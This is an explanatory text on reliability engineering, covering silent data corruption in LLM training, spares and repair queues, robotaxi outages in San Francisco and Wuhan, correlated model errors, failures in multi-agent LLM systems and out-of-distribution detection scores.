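Finding the faulty machine can take much longer than replacing it. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced these to seven servers after investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had jumped by more than ten million. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that affected only some types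 of data and took more than eight hours of stress testing to locate.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on its position. Many models train with numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and seven for the digits m:

value = ± 1.m × 2^(e − 127)

Flipping a bit in the digits of a floating-point number changes its value by at most half. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves the value. Each higher exponent bit squares that factor, giving 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion, and so on.

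Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits at each position while training a small language model for 1,000 steps. Flips in the sign, the digits and the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the model's final error, so training tolerated individual values that were wrong by a factor of up to 16. Flips in the next two exponent bits, which change a value by a factor of 256 or 65,536, raised the error. Flips in the three highest bits produced invalid values, which can spread through later calculations and halt training. The researchers introduced far more faults than occur in real clusters, so their results identify the harmful faults but don't measure how often they occur.

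In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests, paired each with a healthy server, and trained identical models on both. The software they used gives exactly the same results on any two healthy machines, so any difference between the two models came from corruption.

When the researchers trained models from scratch, the faulty servers produced almost the same training error as the healthy ones, but the models' weights drifted apart. On one server nothing differed for 450 steps, and then the weights diverged quickly. The divergence did little harm. When the researchers adapted an existing model to answer questions, most of the models trained on faulty servers were about as accurate as the one trained on a healthy server. Their answers differed from that model's no more than those of a model trained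 on the same examples in a different order. Weights also drifted at similar rates on most of the servers, although some servers made errors far more often than others. A few small errors seem to be enough to put training on a different but equally good path.

One server produced a reading-comprehension model that scored zero, compared with 91 per cent for the healthy version. The training error had jumped near the end of the run. The same server produced normal models for mathematics and science questions. On other servers, the error jumped in the middle of the run, and training had time to recover.

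A single badly timed error may have caused the jump. The experiment does not show that earlier errors built up to it, although the case looks like a gradual decline followed by a sudden failure. Some of the 15 servers had passed their tests when new and failed them only after use in training, so a long training run can start on sound hardware and continue after that hardware becomes faulty.

Corruption works differently once a model is in use, because answering a question does not change the weights. A miscalculation spoils one answer, or a series of answers if an agent uses the result, but a flipped bit in the stored weights can affect every answer until someone reloads the model. Sun and others, cited by Altenbernd and colleagues, found that random bit flips significantly reduced the quality of language models' output and that larger models were no more resistant. A wrong answer from a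 faulty chip looks the same to a user as an ordinary mistake.

### When repairs fall behind failures

Suppose a delivery company needs 500 robots at work every day and owns 520, so it has 20 spares. Each working robot breaks down about once in 200 days, which makes 2.5 failures a day across the fleet. Technicians repair 2.2 robots a day. The number of broken robots grows by 0.3 a day, and the spares last for

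20 / (2.5 − 2.2) ≈ 67 days

Until then, the company sends out 500 robots every morning and customers notice no problem. After that, it doesn't have enough robots, even though they are as reliable as on the first day and its technicians work just as fast.

The result is sensitive to the repair rate because the formula divides by a small difference. The spares would last 200 days at 2.4 repairs a day, but 40 days at 2.0. Buying 20 more spares would only double how long the supply lasts, whereas repairing 0.3 more robots a day would remove the shortage.

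Real failures happen at irregular intervals. If failures and repairs both happen at random times with these average rates, the spares run out after 44 days on average. In the first weeks, technicians sometimes have no broken robots to repair, and they cannot make up the lost time later.

What happens after the spares run out depends on what the company does about its orders. It could keep them all and run the remaining robots for longer hours. Total wear would then stay the same, so the fleet would still have 2.5 failures a day and lose 0.3 robots a day. Or it could accept fewer orders and keep each robot on normal hours. With N robots at work, the fleet would have N/200 failures a day, and its size would change at the rate

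dN/dt = 2.2 − N/200

This is zero when N is 440, so the fleet would shrink more and more slowly towards 440 robots.

| Days after the spares run out | Robots at work, all orders kept | Robots at work, orders reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 470 | 476 |
| 200 | 440 | 462 |
| 400 | 380 | 448 |

The number of robots never drops suddenly in either column. A sudden stop requires a job that cannot run with even one unit missing, as is usual in training a large model. Lablup's cluster had 60 servers for training and three in reserve. With 17 failures in 55 days, the reserve would have lasted about ten days without repairs, and the next failure would have stopped training. In practice, a restart fixed many of the faults. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run that also used 60 servers, with four in reserve, and had hardware trouble almost every week.

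ByteDance found that when a job uses tens of thousands of GPUs, there are too few spare machines to replace all those in use, so engineers have to identify the faulty ones before restarting. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each of which trains on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, its group drops out for repair and the others continue with less data per step. In a trial on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time lost per failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent. Experiments on 256 GPUs suggest that the changing amount of data does not noticeably harm the finished model.

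Suppliers affect the number of spares needed because they affect how long each repair takes. If repairs keep pace with failures, the average number of broken units is the failure rate multiplied by the repair time. With 2.5 failures a day and eight days per repair, 20 robots are away on average, which equals the number of spares. If parts take two days longer to arrive, the average rises to 25 and the company is five robots short. AI clusters depend on suppliers in the same way. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

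A system can need more spare machines than its average availability suggests. Each GPU server on Delta was available 99.5 per cent of the time, or about seven minutes of downtime a day on average. But the downtime comes in long stretches, and one server took 23 hours to return to service after a single error. Cui and colleagues estimate from simulations that a larger system with the same availability would need 5 to 20 per cent more machines than its work requires. Raising availability to 99.9 per cent would cut that reserve to a quarter of its size.

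### Keeping a model up to date

A model needs upkeep too, because its accuracy can fall as the data it receives change. Suppose a medical model is 94 per cent accurate and the hospital requires at least 90 per cent. If accuracy falls by half a point a month, this four-point reserve lasts eight months. If the developer needs three months to collect and label new cases, two to retrain and test the model, and four to get a regulator's approval, the update takes nine months. The model then spends a month below the required accuracy even if work begins on the first day, and five months if work begins only after accuracy has fallen by two points. The Patriot missile system's corrected software also arrived too late, reaching Dhahran a day after the attack.

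Spending more money cannot speed up every step of retraining. A model that predicts whether patients will survive for a year needs examples with known outcomes, and the outcomes for today's patients will not all be known until a year has passed. Staffing can also limit retraining. A team that looks after 40 models, each due for retraining every two years, has to retrain 20 a year. If it can retrain only 15, the backlog grows by five a year. Unlike broken robots, overdue models stay in service, so the backlog may show up only as a slow rise in errors.

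The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has tried to shorten the approval step with predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to an AI-based device and how it will assess each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking separate authorisation for each, according to Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

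In the hospital example, such a plan would remove the four-month wait for approval and cut the update to five months. The developer could then start as late as three months after release and still finish in time. The benefit is greatest for routine changes, such as retraining on recent patients, because the manufacturer has to describe the changes in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission. A sudden change in the patient population may therefore call for an update that the plan does not cover. A plan also does not help a manufacturer that lacks the labelled data or staff for retraining.

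### When a provider withdraws support

Many organisations use a language model that runs on its provider's computers and have no copy of their own. When the provider retires the model, they lose access on a fixed date, even if it still works well. The replacement may respond differently to the instructions and tests they wrote for the old model. A business that needs three months to test a replacement but gets two months' notice has to either interrupt its service or use a model it hasn't finished testing. Users of models with openly available weights can avoid this problem by running their own copies, but they then have to provide the hardware and upkeep.

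OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how dependent ordinary users can become on a model. The company removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, including some who had grown attached to the older model's manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Both times, access ended because the company decided to end it, without any gradual decline in the model's performance.

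A provider may also run out of money. Moxie was a robot for children aged about five to ten that went on sale in 2020 for $799. Its maker, Embodied, was founded in 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. Many children used the robot mainly for conversation, and some families bought it to help autistic children practise social skills.

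Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reports that Moxie used speech recognition to follow what a child said, face recognition to judge the child's emotions, and a large language model to reply. The language model ran on remote computers, so Moxie needed a constant connection to hold a conversation. Embodied also had to pay for every exchange, so a family that had paid $799 once still depended on the company being able to keep paying.

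In December 2024, Embodied told its customers that it was closing. Gizmodo reported that the company could not continue after a lead investor withdrew from a funding round. Embodied expected all the robots to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). The company ruled out refunds except for people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days, as International Business Times' *Children Forced To Bid Farewell To Beloved AI Robot Friend* reported. Parents had to explain to their children why the robot would stop working. Latin Times reported that the service might return if the company did.

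The robots had not worn out, and their motors, cameras and microphones could have worked as well the week after the closure as the week before. But they depended on Embodied's cash reserve, which customers could not see. A company with $6 million that spends $1 million a month more than it earns will run out of money in six months, though its product may work perfectly until then. The investor's decision was also an outside shock, so Moxie only partly fits the pattern of a slow decline that leads to sudden failure by itself. With more cash, Embodied might have had time to look for another investor.

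Moxie's design made the loss worse because, as AppleInsider noted, the robot lacked even a standby mode with limited functions. If Embodied had stored the simpler games and jokes on the robot, children would have lost the open-ended conversations but could have kept playing Simon Says.

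## How one failure spreads to dependent parts

A failure can reach many parts of a larger system in three ways. Parts may share a load, so each has more to do when demand rises or another part stops working. They may depend on the same thing, such as a power supply, a control centre or a software update. For example, the closure of a single company threatened every Moxie robot at once. Or one part may use another's output as input and pass on any errors in it.

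In a cascade, one part's failure causes the next because the parts share a load or pass on errors. Several units can also fail together without affecting one another. This is a common-cause failure, and it happens because the units all depend on the same thing. Real incidents often combine the two.

### Shared load and the overloaded queue

Suppose ten computers divide a service's work equally and each runs at 85 per cent of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine run at 94 per cent, and users notice little. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106 per cent. If overloaded computers crash, the second failure causes a third, and the whole service may be down within minutes. If each computer had started at 60 per cent, the service could lose three and still run the other seven at 86 per cent.

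Delays can become serious before the load reaches capacity. Take a queue with one server, meaning a person or machine that handles requests one at a time, which can deal with 60 requests an hour on average. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and the time each one takes also varies at random, the mean time a request spends waiting and being answered is

W = 60 / (60 − λ) minutes

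| Requests per hour | Share of capacity (per cent) | Mean time in the system (minutes) | Mean number of requests in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 54 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 59.4 | 99 | 100 | 99 |

The first 24 additional requests an hour add 8 minutes to the mean time, and the next 5.4 add another 90 minutes. Requests wait because they come in bunches, and a server with little spare time takes a long time to catch up after each bunch. The table gives long-run averages, and at 59.4 requests an hour, a queue that starts empty takes weeks to reach its average, so a brief surge to that level does much less harm.

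If a server can handle 60 requests an hour, its backlog keeps growing as long as demand exceeds that rate. At 90 requests an hour, 60 are waiting after two hours. If demand then falls to 54, the server can clear only six waiting requests an hour, so it needs about ten hours to clear the backlog. The delay can therefore last much longer than the surge that caused it.

A larger team gives its manager less warning of overload. If fifty people, each as fast as the single server, shared one queue, a request would take about 1.1 minutes at 90 per cent of capacity and about 3 minutes at 99 per cent, so the manager would see almost no change until the team was nearly at capacity. At 110 per cent, the backlog would grow by 300 requests an hour, compared with 6 for the single server.

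These figures illustrate the principle and do not model the staffing of any real company.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, a junction where drivers take turns. In some cases a car first asks a remote assistant, a person at a call centre, to confirm that it can go, and waits in place for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and they had worked in smaller outages.

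Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, allow a fairly detailed reconstruction of the day. Waymo (2026) is the company's own filing, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) is from the city's transport agency.

Some traffic lights were dark by noon. Waymo reports that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. But at 2.20 pm, firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic so that other crews could get in. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back to their depots because its own facilities had lost power.

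At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and the remote assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. An ambulance sent out at 5.14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's line for emergency responders at 5.28 and again at 5.55 to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, another Waymo car was blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called about it at 5.43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

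Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 pm and began parking its cars or bringing them in faster. This ended new trips but did not clear the cars already stopped in the road. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm. From about 3 to 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to the emergency-responder line and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. Service resumed the next day except in areas that still had no power.

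Two of Waymo's queues were therefore overloaded at once, one for cars that needed help and one for people calling to report them. The second had shown signs of trouble six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same line, lasting 38 minutes in total. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### How much of the trouble came from the cars

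Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, a car could not continue without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car in the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority. SFCTA also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, which averaged about two per car.

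Waymo objects that the total does not measure how much its cars affected traffic. Many of the stops had other causes, such as erratic human drivers, congestion from the blackout or another vehicle stopped in front. The company adds that nobody can be certain a car needed help without an expert review of every stop. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo also points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

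In its reply, the city accepts that it cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Its emergency operators received 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars. But it found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. City officials argue that preparing for a larger fleet or a worse emergency matters more than determining exactly which effects the cars caused.

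Waymo's count is too high because it includes ordinary traffic delays, and the city's is too low because it leaves out incidents that busy staff had no time to write down. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city documented at least four. Waymo's objection is a good reason not to treat 1,593 as a measure of harm, but it does not affect the ambulance case, for which the city has a timed record.

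### Why an ordinary reserve was too small

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs a remote assistant 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average 20 cars need help at once, and 35 assistants are nearly always enough. If a blackout raises the share of cars needing help to 20 per cent, 200 cars need an assistant at once, even though each car is working as its designers intended.

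The gap between ordinary and blackout staffing needs widens as the fleet grows. With 2,000 cars, about 60 assistants would be enough on ordinary days, because random peaks and troughs in demand partly cancel out in a larger fleet. The company would need fewer assistants per car than before and could reasonably see this as greater efficiency, but in a blackout it would need 400 assistants. Waymo acknowledged something similar when it wrote that it was adjusting its confirmation checks to its "current scale".

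Waymo disclosed at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with their base when mobile phone service failed, which Waymo did not mention in its filing. Failed connections can explain at most some of the stops, because a complete loss of contact would have reduced the requests reaching the assistants, and Waymo describes a surge.

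Stopped cars may also have created more work for the assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that pictures from the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause spiralling delays, worse than a staff shortage alone would cause. To free cars that are blocking each other, the assistants have to release them in the right order, which is difficult if the software treats every car as independent.

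The queue with one server shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose it receives 45 ordinary requests an hour, and each car in the queue blocks others and so causes one more request an hour. In a rough calculation with average queue lengths, requests and answers balance at two levels, 5 cars in the queue and 9. The lower level is stable. Above 9, each additional car adds more work than the server can handle, so if a burst of trouble leaves 12 cars waiting, the queue will keep growing after the burst ends. At 46 ordinary requests an hour there is no stable level, even though the server can handle 60.

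This is the same fold described earlier with the marble and dish, but in a queue. It is uncertain whether San Francisco came near one. Reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service, as would happen if the jam was making itself worse. But the power was still out and many cars were still on the road, so an ordinary backlog could have produced the same peak.

The cars coped for about five hours and were in serious difficulty within the next hour, which resembles a gradual decline followed by a sudden failure. But an outside shock started the sequence, and the filings do not give the number of requests per hour, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the load rose steadily towards the assistants' capacity or jumped past it.

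### What Waymo and its regulator did next

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, as saying that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. At the hearing, the company also described more training for staff who answer the emergency line and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

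If Waymo's cars are told about a blackout, they can send fewer requests to remote assistants, which should help more than hiring a few extra assistants. But this also removes a human check in the unusual conditions for which Waymo introduced it, so it is safe only if the cars can handle junctions with dark traffic lights well without help. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can, although Waymo does not say how many involved a remote assistant.

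The regulator had opened a general review of its rules for driverless taxis in August 2025, and in January 2026 it added questions about the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo's representative, citing trade secrets, declined to give the number of stopped cars or a timeline at a conference on 9 January. One of the regulator's judges issued a further ruling on the questions on 12 January, and Waymo published its main figures on 30 January. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the review to address.

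The city disagreed. It asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises to test them, and disclosure of the number, length and location of stops. At the March hearing, Waymo still declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The city has a strong case for disclosure, because those figures would show how close the fleet is to its workload limit before the cars stop.

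### Shared dependence

Engineers often describe common-cause failures with the beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause affecting all the units at once. In the earlier example of three redundant channels, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all three was 0.1 per cent. If 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a common cause, the chance of losing all three rises to about 0.6 per cent. A fourth channel would hardly help, because the common cause alone has a 0.5 per cent chance of disabling every channel.

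The average number of stops per car can hide the risk that a whole fleet will stop at once. Suppose each of 100 cars breaks down on its own once in 1,000 days. Then one car stops about every ten days, and two seldom stop on the same day. If instead the cars never break down on their own but all depend on a service that fails once in 1,000 days, each car stops just as often on average, but all 100 stop together after years without a stop.

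On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8.57 pm, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* gives the police's preliminary figure as more than 100 cars, out of hundreds that Baidu operated in the city. Carscoops puts the number at around 200 and mentions several collisions. Police reported no injuries.

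Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road with traffic passing on both sides. One man told Chinese media that the emergency button was useless and that the car cut off his repeated calls for help. After he had been in it for nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the side of the road. If his account is right, the car could still drive, and the problem that stopped it was outside the car.

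Police attributed the halt to a "system malfunction" without explaining it, and published accounts disagree on the cause. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, drawing on Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers, acting without authorisation, had ordered moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. Carscoops attributes the same story to an unnamed source. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) says instead that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's remote computers and stopped as a fallback, but it gives no source. NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that Baidu had still not published the specific cause.

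In both explanations, many cars could fail at once because they all obeyed the same command or needed the same connection. Neither requires the cars to have degraded beforehand. On the evidence so far, the Wuhan failure was sudden, and better maintenance of the individual cars would not have prevented it.

The consequences spread to other companies. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide (Fortune, 2026, citing Bloomberg), so Baidu's competitors could not add cars or move into new cities. Two of them, Pony.ai and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally. Both depended on the same regulators as Baidu, though no one has reported that they shared software with its cars. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly in suburban districts with simpler traffic.

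A draft national standard completed in June requires a driving system to choose a reasonable course of action with its own on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网. This rule would protect against a lost connection, but not against a valid command to stop sent over a working connection.

### Stranded on the Fourth of July

San Francisco's driverless taxis got stuck again on 4 July 2026, this time with the traffic lights working. Heavy traffic after a firework display at the Golden Gate Bridge trapped Waymo cars around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed. Accounts differ on how many cars were stranded, and The Machine Record reports only "dozens" (*Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its normal operations.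 Barmann (2026) reports that the mayor approached the state about the cars' part in the traffic and what could be done about it (*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

The cars depended on the same few roads to leave the area and reach a charger. A car can wait in a queue only as long as its battery lasts. If it has 6 kilowatt-hours left and its computers, sensors and air conditioning use 2 kilowatts while it stands still, it can wait for three hours. During that time, it looks like any other car in the queue to passengers and other drivers. Once the battery is empty, the car cannot move, and the cars behind it use up more of their own charge because they have to wait longer.

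This incident is the closest one here to a slow loss that ends in an abrupt failure. The evidence is thin because the accounts do not include the charge each car had when the jam began, and some cars may have arrived with nearly empty batteries. The date of the display, unlike that of the blackout, was known in advance, so Waymo could have kept cars with little charge away from the area. The changes it had described after December dealt mainly with dark traffic lights and emergency communications, and improvements in those areas would not free a car from a traffic jam.

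### Models that share mistakes

AI models can have common-cause failures too, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

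In one comparison, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when their designs and developers differed. Having three models vote on an answer therefore catches fewer mistakes than one would expect from their separate accuracy figures. Overlapping training data is probably one reason, but the comparison alone cannot establish which shared feature is responsible. Because it used questions with fixed options, it is also weaker evidence about open-ended work, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

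### Errors passed between models

A model can also fail because another model has changed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, describes several ways this happens. "Technical debt" refers to shortcuts that save work at first but create more work later.

A team can save work by correcting an existing model instead of training a new one. Suppose a delivery company has a model that estimates journey times, and its estimates for the city centre are 10 minutes too low. A second team needs good estimates for the centre, so it trains a small model that takes the first model's output and learns to add 10 minutes. When the first model's developers later fix the fault, the second model still adds 10 minutes, so its estimates become 10 minutes too high.

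The company's deliveries became less punctual when the first model became more accurate. Sculley and colleagues use the term "correction cascade" for this arrangement, in which a second model corrects the first. If further models correct the second one, improving any single model can eventually make the whole system worse. They suggest teaching the original model to distinguish the special cases, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

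If a model's predictions are stored where anyone in the company can read them, other teams can start using them without asking, and the team that runs the model may not know that others depend on it. The company can restrict access to the predictions, or a dependent team can keep a frozen copy of the model. A frozen copy does not change without warning, but it gradually goes out of date as the world changes.

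Errors can spread between models that have no direct link. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment firms whose models predict share prices. Each firm's trades move the prices that the other firm's model uses, so a bug in one model can change what the other firm buys. Engineers at either firm could inspect their entire system without finding the connection.

This account comes from the engineers' experience and reasoning, and the paper does not measure how often such failures occur. It does explain that they can look sudden because dependences between models accumulate over years without affecting performance, and their effect appears when somebody updates one of the models.

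### Teams of language-model agents

Some developers divide a task among several language-model agents. For example, one agent may plan the work, another write the code and a third check it. Each agent reads what the others have written, so an early mistake can reach all of them. Dividing the work can also help, because one agent may notice what another missed.

Whether errors spread or die out depends on how many agents receive each message and how critically they read it. Suppose every agent that accepts a false statement sends it to three others, and each of those accepts it with probability q. One false statement leads to 3q more in the next round, (3q)² in the round after that, and so on. As long as 3q is below 1, the expected total in a large group, including the first, is

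1 / (1 − 3q)

The total is about 1.4 when q is 10 per cent, 2.5 when it is 20 per cent and 10 when it is 30 per cent. Above a third, the error keeps spreading until every agent has received it. The formula has the same shape as the one for the queue because in both cases the system deals with trouble only slightly faster than new trouble arrives. A small decline in checking quality could therefore turn local mistakes into a general failure.

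*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined seven openly available multi-agent systems and found that they failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks. The systems worked on different tasks, so their failure rates do not show which is most reliable, and they used language models that are now old. Experts read about 150 records of the agents' work and sorted the failures into 14 types. More than 40 per cent of the failures came from flaws in the system's design, such as unclear instructions about each agent's role. Roughly a third came from agents that ignored or misunderstood one another, and the rest came from poor checking of the result.

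In one example, an agent that handled a phone application had the information that the login username was a phone number. It did not pass this on to the supervising agent, which did not ask. The supervisor tried to log in several times with the wrong username and then gave up. Neither agent had to make a difficult judgment, and a single agent with the same information might well have succeeded.

Researchers can study how far errors spread by introducing them on purpose. Huang, Zhou and colleagues did this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) by making one agent in a team unreliable and measuring the team's results in programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. They compared teams whose agents worked in a line, teams whose agents discussed as equals, and teams with a leader above agents that also talked to one another. Performance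 fell by 5.5 per cent in teams with a leader, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the other two arrangements.

Teams recovered up to 96 per cent of the performance lost to the faulty agent when the researchers added an agent that reviewed messages or let agents challenge what they received. That is the best result rather than the typical one, and mistakes that researchers insert may be easier to spot than those a model makes by itself. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that a team's organisation affects how much damage one faulty agent can do.

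Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends partly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team and task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. This is consistent with errors and missing information passing from step to step.

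The same study reports that errors grew 17-fold in teams whose agents worked separately without checking each other, and about 4-fold in teams with a coordinator. The 17-fold figure cannot be a ratio of failed tasks, because the single agents in the study failed on far more than 6 per cent of tasks, and 17 times that rate would exceed 100 per cent. The comparison between the two kinds of team is more useful than either number, and it agrees with the finding that a leader limits the damage.

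When a multi-agent system fails, it is hard to find where the failure began. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure records from 127 such systems. People marked the decisive error in each record, defined as the earliest step at which a correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then asked language models to find it. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. An operator who used such a method to resume work from just before the error would usually choose the wrong step, and might restart the agents with the error still in their notes.

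## Detecting single inputs outside the training data

Because it is so hard to find where a failure began, operators have good reason to check for unusual inputs as they arrive. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input separately for how familiar it is and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

Most detectors reuse numbers that a classifier computes anyway. When a picture enters the network, the second-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, which summarise what the network has picked up from the picture. The last layer turns the features into one number per category, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

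pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

A score can use the features, the logits or the probabilities. To set the threshold, the developer computes the score for a few thousand normal inputs that the network did not train on and picks a value that, say, 95 per cent of them exceed. This step needs no OOD inputs, which helps because the developer seldom knows what they will look like.

### Four scores

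The simplest score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any category. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested it on pictures, text and speech. A classifier can give one category a high probability even for an unfamiliar picture, because the exponentials in the softmax turn a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91 per cent. Real digits usually got even higher probabilities, so the score could rank inputs fairly well, even though 91 per cent was absurdly high confidence for noise.

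The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits before the softmax:

score = log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Liu and colleagues detect unfamiliar inputs with a score equal to the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is the negative of what they call the energy. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 11, 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as 6, −4 and −4, but their scores are about 11 and 6. Training tends to raise the score for inputs like the training data, so a low score suggests an unfamiliar input even when one category has a much higher probability than the rest. In one of their examples, a photograph like the training data and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had highest probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

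The Mahalanobis distance uses the features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual formula:

score = −min over c of (f − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)ᵀ

f is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average list for category c, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The formula gives the squared distance to the nearest category average, scaled by the features' normal variation. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An input that differs from the average by 4 in the first feature alone has a squared distance of 16, while one that differs by 4 in the second alone has a squared distance of 0.64.

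A fourth score is the distance to the nearest training examples:

score = −‖f − f₍ₖ₎‖

where f₍ₖ₎ holds the features of the k-th closest training example. Using the fiftieth closest, for instance, prevents one odd training picture from making its surroundings look familiar. This score also copes with categories that form several clusters. If pictures of black cats and white cats form two separate groups, their average lies in a gap where no cat has ever been, and the Mahalanobis distance would treat an input in that gap as a typical cat. The price is that the developer has to store the features of the training set and search them for every input.

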